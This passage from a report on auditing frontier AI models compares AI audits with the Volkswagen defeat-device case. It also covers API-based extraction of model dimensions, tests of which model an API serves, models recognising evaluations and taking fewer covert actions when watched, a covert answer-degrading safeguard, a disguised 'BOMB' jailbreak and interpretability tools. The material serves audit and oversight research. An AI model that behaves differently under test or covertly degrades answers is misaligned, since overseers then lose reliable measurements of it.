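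The auditor could also check a developer's documents by trying to repeat the tests they describe. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with weapons. An auditor could try to repeat the test from the written description alone, and record an error whenever the questions, settings or scoring rules were missing or gave a different result. This would require access to the model version that the developer tested. A successful repeat would prove less than the committee's prototypes did, because it would show only that the developer had described the test correctly.

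Secrecy does not have to prevent public accountability. The committee's members could not speak publicly, but anyone could read how many errors were open and whether Microsoft was meeting its deadlines. An AI auditor could publish similar figures without revealing the documents. It would also need to report how many people looked for errors and for how long. Otherwise, a developer with a careless auditor, who would find fewer errors, would look better than one with a thorough auditor.

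These powers need a firm legal basis. Microsoft accepted the committee as part of a settlement after losing in court, and few AI developers are in that position. In Europe, the 2007 ruling showed that a regulator cannot assume it has the authority to send an outside expert into a company, so a law such as the EU's AI Act has to state its access powers explicitly.

Frontier models do not stay in use long enough for an audit that begins only after a dispute. Testers would need to be in place, and the format of the documents agreed, before a model's release. Developers would also have to write the documents while training the model, as Microsoft eventually decided to document new protocols while developing them.

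## Volkswagen's engine software: reverse engineering used for an audit

Compaq, Accolade and Samba's programmers studied other companies' products to build their own. The West Virginia University engineers who reported on three diesel cars in 2014 wanted to know whether the cars were as clean on the road as in the official test, and found that two Volkswagens were not. Their purpose makes this case the closest of the software precedents to an audit.

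In the US, a carmaker needs regulators' approval before it can sell a new model. The car takes an emissions test on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place. The main US test, FTP-75, lasts about 31 minutes and prescribes the car's speed throughout. The speeds are public so that anyone can repeat the test, but publishing them also lets a carmaker program a car to recognise the test.

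Volkswagen's engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine, weakened the emission controls when it determined that the car was not being tested. US rules call this a defeat device, which means anything that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. The rules allow exceptions, such as for starting the engine or protecting the vehicle from damage.

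### Three cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned the road tests. European researchers had already found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on certain routes. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the first contact came from Horiba, a maker of emissions-measuring equipment. West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. In later slides, the university said luck played a major part (West Virginia University, 2019).

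For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues rented two cars from separate agencies, got a third from a private owner, and checked all three for fault codes. They installed a portable system in each car to measure its exhaust during driving. The five routes included a motorway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres. The Los Angeles street route was nearly the same one engineers had used decades earlier to develop the official test.

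Two of the cars also went through the official test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Method of removing nitrogen oxides | Official test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap that stores them and needs regular cleaning | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
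| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injected into the exhaust | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another make) | Urea injected into the exhaust | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The report did not name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two with high emissions as Volkswagens.

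Several details make the comparison convincing. The team checked the portable system against laboratory instruments. All the road tests began with a warm engine, which should have favoured the cars because a cold engine usually emits more. Car C showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving. Car B sometimes met it too, on flat stretches of a 4,000-kilometre trip between Los Angeles and Seattle, although it averaged six times the limit on the trip's motorways.

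Thompson and colleagues looked for technical explanations for the high emissions. Car A emitted up to 90% more nitrogen oxides while burning soot out of its particle filter, perhaps because this interfered with cleaning its nitrogen oxide trap. But a 90% increase is less than a doubling, so it could not explain a result 15 times the limit. Thompson and colleagues also warned against generalising from three cars. Their measurements showed a large discrepancy but could not show that anyone had intended it.

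### Sixteen months to an admission

Unlike the university, CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could make Volkswagen explain the results, because the company needed their approval to sell its next models. They investigated further and made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. In September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings for tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015).

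On 18 September, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 four-cylinder cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The notice, as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists some of the signals the software used to detect a test: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In normal driving, the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A week after the notice, the agency added screening for defeat devices to its testing. In November, after Volkswagen's first admission, it issued a second notice, for cars with larger engines.

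European regulators had been in a weaker position than US regulators. ICCT (2015) found that US regulators repeated the tests for about 15% of new vehicles and also retested cars already on the road. European authorities did not repeat tests before approval. Only some European countries checked cars in use, and the results had no legal consequences.

After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and emissions averaged more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. The European response was milder than the American one, partly because the carmakers openly argued that exemptions in the rules covered their devices. Road tests could not settle that argument because it was about what the law allowed.

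### How the software ruled out a test

The technical details came out later, in 2017, when Contag, Li and colleagues published *How They Did It*. They worked out how the device operated by examining firmware, the software stored in the engine control unit. Bosch, a parts supplier, provided the unit and its code, and carmakers adapted them to each model by choosing the settings.

The device depended on one signal, which Bosch's documentation called the "acoustic condition". The software decided whether to leave it on in three steps.

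1. **Starting.** It turned the signal on if the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within set ranges. The ranges were so wide that nearly any start qualified.
2. **Driving.** It kept comparing the distance covered with the time elapsed. Every official test has its own pattern of distance over time, and the software stored an upper and a lower limit around each pattern. Once a car had strayed outside every pair of limits, the signal went off.
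3. **Steering.** Nobody needs to steer a car on rollers. Some later versions therefore stopped treating a drive as a possible test, for the less precise patterns, if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for a second.

The software thus treated each drive as a test until something ruled that out. It might run the engine cleanly for the first few minutes of an ordinary trip, but it was unlikely to let the engine pollute during an official test.

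When the signal went off, other parts of the software changed how the engine injected fuel and how much exhaust it recirculated. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York State that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the standard required 120,000.

The researchers relied heavily on leaked documents to understand the software. Bosch's "function sheets" diagrammed its logic and named its variables. The sheets were not meant for the public, but car enthusiasts who modify engines traded them online, along with files that showed where each variable was stored. The researchers could not be certain the documents were authentic, so they checked important parts against the firmware. They had no function sheet for the steering check and reconstructed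 it from the code.

They then wrote a program, CurveDiff, that could analyze firmware without the documents. It searched for places where the code looked up two curves for the same moment and checked whether a third value, the distance, lay between them. It then compared the curves with published emissions tests. The firmware came partly from the enthusiasts and partly from Volkswagen's own website for repair shops.

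CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 of 963 firmware images, typically in less than two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 73 of these, every test pattern was switched off. The images were not a random sample, so the 44% figure is a poor guide to the share of Volkswagen's cars with the device. The study provides better evidence of how the device developed. Versions from 2005 had no test patterns, while versions from 2007 had five and some later ones had ten. The steering check appeared in firmware dated December 2014, when CARB was already investigating.

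CurveDiff could find only devices that worked like Volkswagen's. The researchers found a different kind in the Fiat 500X by hand, again using a function sheet. It was little more than a timer that made the car clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. The timer did not need one, because the official European test lasted less than 20 minutes.

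### The dispute over access to vehicle software

While CARB and the EPA were still investigating Volkswagen, the US Copyright Office was considering whether to let car owners bypass the locks on their vehicles' software. The digital rights group EFF and others had asked for exemptions from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Carmakers and the tractor maker John Deere objected.

The EPA also objected, in a letter that the U.S. Copyright Office dates to 17 July 2015, two months before the notice of violation. The agency feared that owners would use the access to disable emission controls. Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop You From Modifying Your Car Software* quotes the EPA's warning that the exemptions could "slow or reverse gains made under the Clean Air Act" and make the ban on tampering harder to enforce.

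After Volkswagen's admission, EFF argued that section 1201 had shielded the company's code from independent investigators. The law may well have discouraged some of them, but an exemption might not have exposed the device much sooner. The university's engineers found the discrepancy without examining the software, and Contag and colleagues had access to leaked diagrams and knew what they were looking for. The EPA's worry about tampering was reasonable, but the Clean Air Act already prohibited tampering, and blocking the exemption would also have hindered people who wanted to check the manufacturer.

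Maria Pallante, then Register of Copyrights, agreed with NTIA that the safety and environmental objections had "at best a very tenuous nexus to copyright protection". In her recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, she concluded that copying engine software for repair was probably fair use, because the software was functional and nobody bought it separately from the car. She still proposed a twelve-month delay so that other agencies could prepare.

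The Librarian adopted the exemption in October 2015. It allowed a vehicle's authorised owner to bypass a lock for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification, provided this broke no EPA rules (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office issues DMCA exemptions for automotive software, jailbreaking smart TVs*, 2015). It did not clearly let an owner have an expert do this, and Pallante suggested that Congress consider changing the law on that point. A separate exemption covered research into security flaws, but a manufacturer's deliberate setting is not obviously a security flaw.

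### Checking a model outside the official test

Like the university, an AI auditor could test the same product under official conditions and again in ordinary use. If a developer reports that its model refuses dangerous requests in a published set of test questions, the auditor could put similar requests inside long conversations or coding tasks, where customers might make them, and look for a large drop in refusals. The comparison is especially important because some models can recognise tests.

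The two results can differ without any cheating. Mountain driving is harder on an engine than the official test, and a long conversation may be harder for a model than a single question. To find the cause, the auditor would have to change one condition at a time. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes a seven-step method of this sort, which tests the vehicle for suspicious changes in emission controls without reading its code.

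Investigators needed three kinds of evidence in the Volkswagen case. Road tests revealed the discrepancy, regulators obtained the admission, and analysis of the firmware showed how the device worked and how it had changed. An audit agreement could similarly provide for tests by outsiders, written explanations from the developer and an inspection of the system. Inconsistencies among them would show the auditor what to investigate next.

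As with Microsoft's documentation, an outsider's finding achieves little unless someone with power over the company acts on it. But the university only needed a result serious enough for CARB and the EPA to demand an explanation, not proof that Volkswagen had cheated.

### What a car tester has and an AI auditor lacks

The university's engineers could get the cars without asking Volkswagen and test them where the company could not watch. An auditor who works through an API has no copy of the model, and the developer can see the requests and change the model between tests. Using ordinary customer accounts would only make the auditor harder to notice.

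Car testers also had a legal limit on emissions, in grams per mile, and an official method of measuring them. There is no comparable unit for how much a model helps someone make a weapon. An auditor and a developer could agree on what the model said in every test and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

The biggest difference between Volkswagen's software and an AI model is that people wrote Volkswagen's test-detection logic. Bosch had drawn a diagram of it, and CurveDiff could search hundreds of firmware images for the same pattern. A model can learn during training to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to, so there may be no such code, and the developer may not have intended the behaviour.

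The US definition of a defeat device concerns what the device does to emissions in normal use, so it avoids the question of intent. A rule for AI could likewise require developers to correct a safeguard that works markedly worse in ordinary use than in testing, whatever the reason. An auditor could then establish a breach by measuring behaviour, provided the rule defined what to measure.

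## Testing AI models through their public interfaces

Anyone who can open an account can test a frontier model through its API, without asking for special access or explaining why. Samba's programmers learned most of what they knew about Windows networking from servers' replies alone, and outsiders have used the same method to measure parts of AI models that developers kept secret. They can also often tell when a service has swapped one model for another, but showing that a model is safe is much harder.

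### Measuring a model's width from its answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. It calculates the scores by multiplying a fixed table of weights by the hidden vector, an internal list of numbers that represents the text so far. The vector's length, called the model's width, is usually much smaller than the number of tokens in its vocabulary.

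Suppose a toy model has a four-word vocabulary and a hidden vector of two numbers. The score for "yes" is the first number, the score for "no" is the second, the score for "maybe" is their sum, and the score for "never" is twice the first plus the second.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
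| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

An outsider sees only the scores. Row C equals row A plus twice row B, and the scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of rows A and B, because two internal numbers can vary in only two independent ways. The number of independent rows in a table is called its rank. Here the rank stays at two however many prompts the outsider tries, so the outsider can infer that the hidden vector contains two numbers.

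In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this principle to real models. They first tested it on six models with published weights, and for five of them their estimate was within one dimension of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 rather than the nominal 768. They found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions, so their estimate was more informative than the documented width.

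Commercial APIs did not return every score, but some showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Combining these two features revealed the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older models, ada and babbage. For under $20, they also recovered the whole final layer of both, except for an unavoidable ambiguity in how the internal numbers are arranged. Measuring the width of two GPT-3.5 models cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths and asked the researchers not to publish them.

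OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive to use. The paper suggests several defences, such as forbidding customers to use both features in one request or adding noise to the scores. Another is to pad the final layer with meaningless dimensions so that the model looks wider than it is, which would mislead auditors as much as people trying to steal the model. Some of these defences remove features that researchers had been using to control a model's output.

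The method stops at the final layer because the earlier layers do more than mix numbers in fixed proportions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper and can detect a narrow layer that the rank alone would miss, but this is still information about size. A model's width roughly indicates the whole model's size, but it is almost useless for judging whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

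### Checking which model is answering

An auditor needs to know that the answers come from the model named in the report. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical check that needs only the text of the model's answers. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and compares the answers position by position. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the API is probably serving something else.

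The test typically caught 77.4% of altered models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, using about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts. The alterations included storing the weights less precisely, which saves money, and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test caught all complete changes of model except those between members of the Llama family, where it missed about a quarter of them.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested nine companies' APIs for four of Meta's Llama models. They checked 31 combinations of company and model, each for less than a dollar. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than an entirely different model's answers would have.

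It is hard to verify which model an API is serving without a trusted copy to compare it with. Meta publishes its weights, so outsiders can run their own copy, but customers of a closed model can compare the API only with its own earlier answers. This can reveal a change but cannot show that the first answers came from the right model. A developer could let its auditor collect reference answers from the audited checkpoint, and others could then check the public API against them. Some of the prompts would have to stay secret, because otherwise the developer could send those prompts to the audited checkpoint while serving a different model to everyone else.

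The problem is worse when customers buy access from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of the services. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

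Zhang and colleagues also looked for "fingerprints", patterns of answers typical of a particular model, and 11 of 24 model listings failed this check. They caution that a fingerprint supports a conclusion about which model is running but does not prove it. Some harmfulness scores were lower than the official model's, and others were nearly twice as high. A safety study that relied on such a service could therefore have reported on the wrong model without the researchers knowing.

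Official services also change. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that unannounced updates can prevent an investigator from reproducing an incident, and that there is still no established way to certify which model version produced an answer. They recommend saving complete transcripts with timestamps and version numbers, which preserves a record of the incident even if it cannot be reproduced.

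In June 2026 it emerged that an official API could also return deliberately weakened answers. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card describing the model's safety tests and safeguards. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, according to one paragraph of the card, the model would quietly give worse answers to some requests about developing frontier AI. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the card's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. According to WinBuzzer (2026), the API now passes flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user.

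Under the original policy, an auditor measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have reported too low a figure. An identity test would probably have missed the problem, since ordinary prompts did not trigger the safeguard. The visible version is much better for auditors because they can now count the redirected answers separately, though they still cannot find out what Fable 5 would have answered.

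### What ten thousand clean answers prove

Suppose an auditor has the right model, sends it 10,000 requests and sees no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the auditor may have been lucky. If the model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance of N clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/N, at 95% confidence.

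After 10,000 requests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most 3 times in 10,000 uses, or 300 times per million. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could have 30,000 failures a day and still be consistent with that result. To bring the limit down to one failure per million, the auditor would need about three million clean answers and a grading method that misses no failures.

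The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of real ones. Auditors can rarely draw such a sample, because only the developer has records of what its customers ask. Real use also changes. A wording that gets past a safeguard might occur by chance once in ten million requests, then become common after somebody posts it online. An attacker looks for requests that get past the safeguards and reuses them, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of how hard a determined attacker would have to work.

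For this reason auditors also search deliberately for failures. Finding one proves that the safeguard can fail, but if they find none, no formula like 3/N applies, because nobody can say how their search compares with an attacker's. A useful report would give the results of random tests and deliberate attacks separately, with the time and money spent on each.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters when the model then behaves differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The 3/N limit doesn't hold for such a model, because its test answers are not a fair sample of its answers elsewhere.

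In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83. People scored 0.92, which means many of the tests were easy to recognise.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, found that a model took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when it believed it was being evaluated than when it did not. Good results in an obvious test may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested.

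By 2026 developers routinely reported on this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on "metagaming" during evaluations and during training. Metagaming is when a model reasons about how someone is testing or grading it. The card also describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's own use of its coding agent. This seems a sensible way to make a test look real, but an outsider can't copy it without that traffic.

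An auditor could check for this through an API by running two versions of a task, one with clear signs of a test and one without. A large difference in behaviour would be good evidence that the signs matter, but a small one would be harder to interpret because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

### Why answers alone are weak evidence

Casper and colleagues gave other reasons in 2024 for thinking that black-box access is insufficient. These reasons apply even to a model that never recognises a test. Commercial products usually filter both requests and answers, so a customer who sees a refusal often can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it. This matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filters.

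Asking the model to explain an answer does not help much, because the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer. When testers find a failure, they can report the request that caused it but usually not the reason. The developer may then fix the model's response to that request while many similar requests still cause the failure.

These arguments are convincing about what black-box tests miss, but they do not quantify how much extra access an auditor needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large the probe was.

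The researchers started with access to the model's output alone. They then added the scores or probabilities behind it, followed by the model's internal layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the output. They repeated this for three audit tasks. In the table, accuracy in the second and third tasks is on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task for the probe | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries |
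|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | Reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 | Reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough |
| Detect when a developer passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Essential: with the output alone, accuracy stayed at about 0.5 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
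| Detect lies by a language model | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Added about 0.17 without internal layers, and 0.06 with them |

To detect unequal treatment, an auditor mainly needs enough outputs, because unequal treatment is a difference between average outputs. A developer that swaps answers can choose a plausible one, so that the output alone contains no sign of the swap. Lie detection was slightly more accurate with 100 examples and one internal layer (0.92) than with 3,000 examples and no internal layers (0.90). With 3,000 examples and one layer, accuracy reached 0.98.

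The most important result for auditors may be that the lie detectors worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lies. The researchers had trained them on models instructed to lie. With full access and the most data, average accuracy was 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on kinds that were not in the probes' training data. One of these was a model under pressure picking a different answer from its usual one, and there the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Adding training examples often slightly reduced performance on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie.

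The study is also a limited guide to frontier audits. The small classifiers took only five numbers as input, and many of the reported results are the best of 64 runs, which probably makes the probes look better than they are. Real auditors would also have fewer examples of known lies. Still, the study weakens the case for a single access rule for every audit. It recommends deciding on access, data and computing power together, based on what the audit is meant to find out. An auditor checking for unequal treatment could accept black-box access in return for more queries, but that would be a bad trade for someone checking whether the developer's answers are genuine.

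In the lie-detection task, the most useful extra information came from a layer close to the hidden vector whose length Carlini and colleagues had measured from outside. A developer could show an auditor only that layer through a controlled connection, and for some tasks this might be nearly as useful as showing every layer. Research on what auditors can do with the weights themselves has also produced mixed results.

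### What defences against copying hide from auditors

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor would like to read this reasoning because it may show that the model recognised a test or considered breaking a rule. Competitors also want it for distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they forbid others to do so.

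Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In October it announced much stronger defences and reported early evidence suggesting that they had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI has taken similar steps. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

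Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, explains part of the method. The API returns Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form, and the customer sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers had found that editing earlier parts of a conversation could make Claude print the reasoning, so the API now rejects such edits unless the customer agrees to drop the reasoning they affect. The rule applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For several other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

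These measures affect auditors in at least four ways.

- **Reading the reasoning.** An outside auditor cannot see it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that protected reasoning "can reveal information withheld from the final answer", which is exactly why an auditor would want it.
- **Changing one detail.** A good way to find out what causes a behaviour is to change one earlier message and run the rest of the conversation again. The auditor can now do this only by dropping the affected reasoning, which changes a second thing at the same time.
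- **Repeating someone else's test.** On four of Anthropic's models, only the account that created the reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use it again. Anthropic links accounts automatically within one organisation, but two independent audit teams would normally belong to different ones.
- **Testing in bulk.** Millions of systematic requests, perhaps from several accounts, may look like distillation. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the October announcement, Anthropic closed some accounts within two hours of an attack, and it charges for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

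The developers' case for these defences is fairly strong. Anthropic argues that copying can spread dangerous abilities because companies have released distilled models without comparable safeguards. Access to a model's reasoning also clearly helps copiers. 许 reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Showing everyone only summaries would reveal less to copiers, but auditors would also lose some of the detail.

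O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. He accepts that it is not always reliable. A model can leave out its real reasons, so an auditor who reads the text may still miss something. That is a reason to treat the reasoning as one kind of evidence among several, but hiding it from auditors removes evidence that nothing else in the API replaces.

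Anthropic's help page offers developers ways to keep their applications working, but none of them makes the reasoning readable. An exemption for approved auditors would weaken the company's protection only slightly, since distillers depend on large numbers of anonymous accounts. But the auditor would no longer be anonymous, so the company would know which requests were tests. It would be safer to use ordinary accounts to see what customers get and an approved account to read the reasoning behind similar answers. If the model behaved better on the approved account, the auditor would have the same kind of discrepancy that the West Virginia engineers found between laboratory and road tests.

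## Analysing a model's weights: why full access does not yield a specification

An auditor who has a model's weights can test it without filters or usage limits and record every number it calculates. With software, that much access would normally be enough to write a specification, given time. People designed the BIOS calls and even the Office file formats, so IBM and Microsoft could have written complete descriptions and kept them private. The developer of a frontier model has no such description to withhold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, explains that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn". Even if a court ordered a developer to hand over everything it had, the auditor would still have to find out what the model does.

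### Five differences from a file format

| | File format or protocol | Behaviour of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of functions | The specification can list every command or type of record | Any text is a valid input, and nobody has a list of what the model can do with it |
| Repeatable output | The same request nearly always gets the same reply | The same question can get different answers, so a description has to give frequencies |
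| Meaning of each part | A programmer chose what each field means | Training set the weights, and one unit of the network often serves several unrelated purposes |
| Test of correctness | The file opens, or the other machine accepts the message | A description can fit every answer so far and fail on the next one |
| Stability between versions | The owner keeps old behaviour so that customers' files and machines still work | Further training can change almost any answer |

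A very small change to a model's input can change its answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function that returned a random number from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The renaming made no difference to what the function did. A specification would need an entry for every effect like this, and nobody knows how many there are.

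Some of these differences are only a matter of degree. Windows NT did not always give the same reply to the same request either, and Microsoft struggled to document protocols written by people who had since left the company. But its engineers could read source code in which a person had named each part and given it a purpose. A model's weights also determine how it responds, but nobody chose a purpose for any individual weight.

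### How researchers reverse engineer a network

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this field, is a form of reverse engineering. Researchers record the network's activations and try to work out which calculations produced an answer.

Finding out what each unit responds to often doesn't explain a network because of superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has units, so each unit has to help represent several. The table shows a toy layer with two units and three subjects.

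| Subject of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| Poetry | 1 | 1 |
| Texas and France together | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to both Texas and poetry, so neither label alone describes it. An observer has to look at both units to identify the subject, and even then can't tell a text about poetry from one about both Texas and France. Real layers have far more units, which makes it easier to keep concepts distinct.

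A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It converts the list of activations, h, into a longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

f = φ(Wh + b)

h ≈ Vf + c

Training sets the numbers in W, V, b and c. The function φ turns low values into zero. Training also penalises active features, so only a few are active for any one text. A sparse autoencoder for the toy layer would have three features. It would represent (1, 1) as poetry, because that takes one active feature instead of two. This would usually be correct, because few texts are about both Texas and France. Researchers, or an AI model they use, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

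Features show which concepts are present but not how the model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced a four-step method for following the calculation from one feature to the next.

1. **Replace.** The researchers train a more readable network, built from features, to imitate part of the model.
2. **Trace.** For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. Wherever the imitation differs from the model, they add a correction that nobody can interpret.
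3. **Simplify.** They remove weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand.
4. **Intervene.** They suppress or activate some of the features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as predicted.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, using a replacement network of 30 million features. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

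"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are the successes, and according to the paper, even those captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In one case, a disguised prompt led the model to spell out "BOMB" from the first letters of other words and then begin giving instructions. The graph showed how the model had produced the word, but not why the features that normally lead to a refusal had stayed mostly inactive. This kind of gap matters to an auditor. To explain the inactivity, the researchers had to form a hypothesis and test it separately.

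The method is also slow, because it explains one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues usually understood the overall picture within one or two hours, before any follow-up checks. At that rate, a thousand prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, though AI agents could now do some of the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version that outsiders can use on some models with published weights. But Barez and colleagues report that training the replacement network can take thousands of hours of processor time even for a model with 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

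### Better tools and harder tests in 2026

The natural language autoencoder, a new tool in 2026, describes activations in ordinary sentences. One language model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Researchers train the two together until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The news site Noqta reports that in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised about 26% of one set of coding tests as tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* puts the figure for real conversations below 1%.

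The descriptions are easy to read but can be false. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents ways to reduce the number of false claims. It also reports that longer training improved every measure at first but could later make the tool worse at some auditing tasks, so a tool that gets better at rebuilding activations does not necessarily give an auditor better evidence.

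Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's activations help to explain its behaviour. They collected odd behaviours, many of them from real users' prompts, and measured which changes to the prompt altered the behaviour. An AI agent then read the transcript and predicted whether a particular change would have an effect. Some agents could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an "activation oracle", which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, and the result held with agents from three companies.

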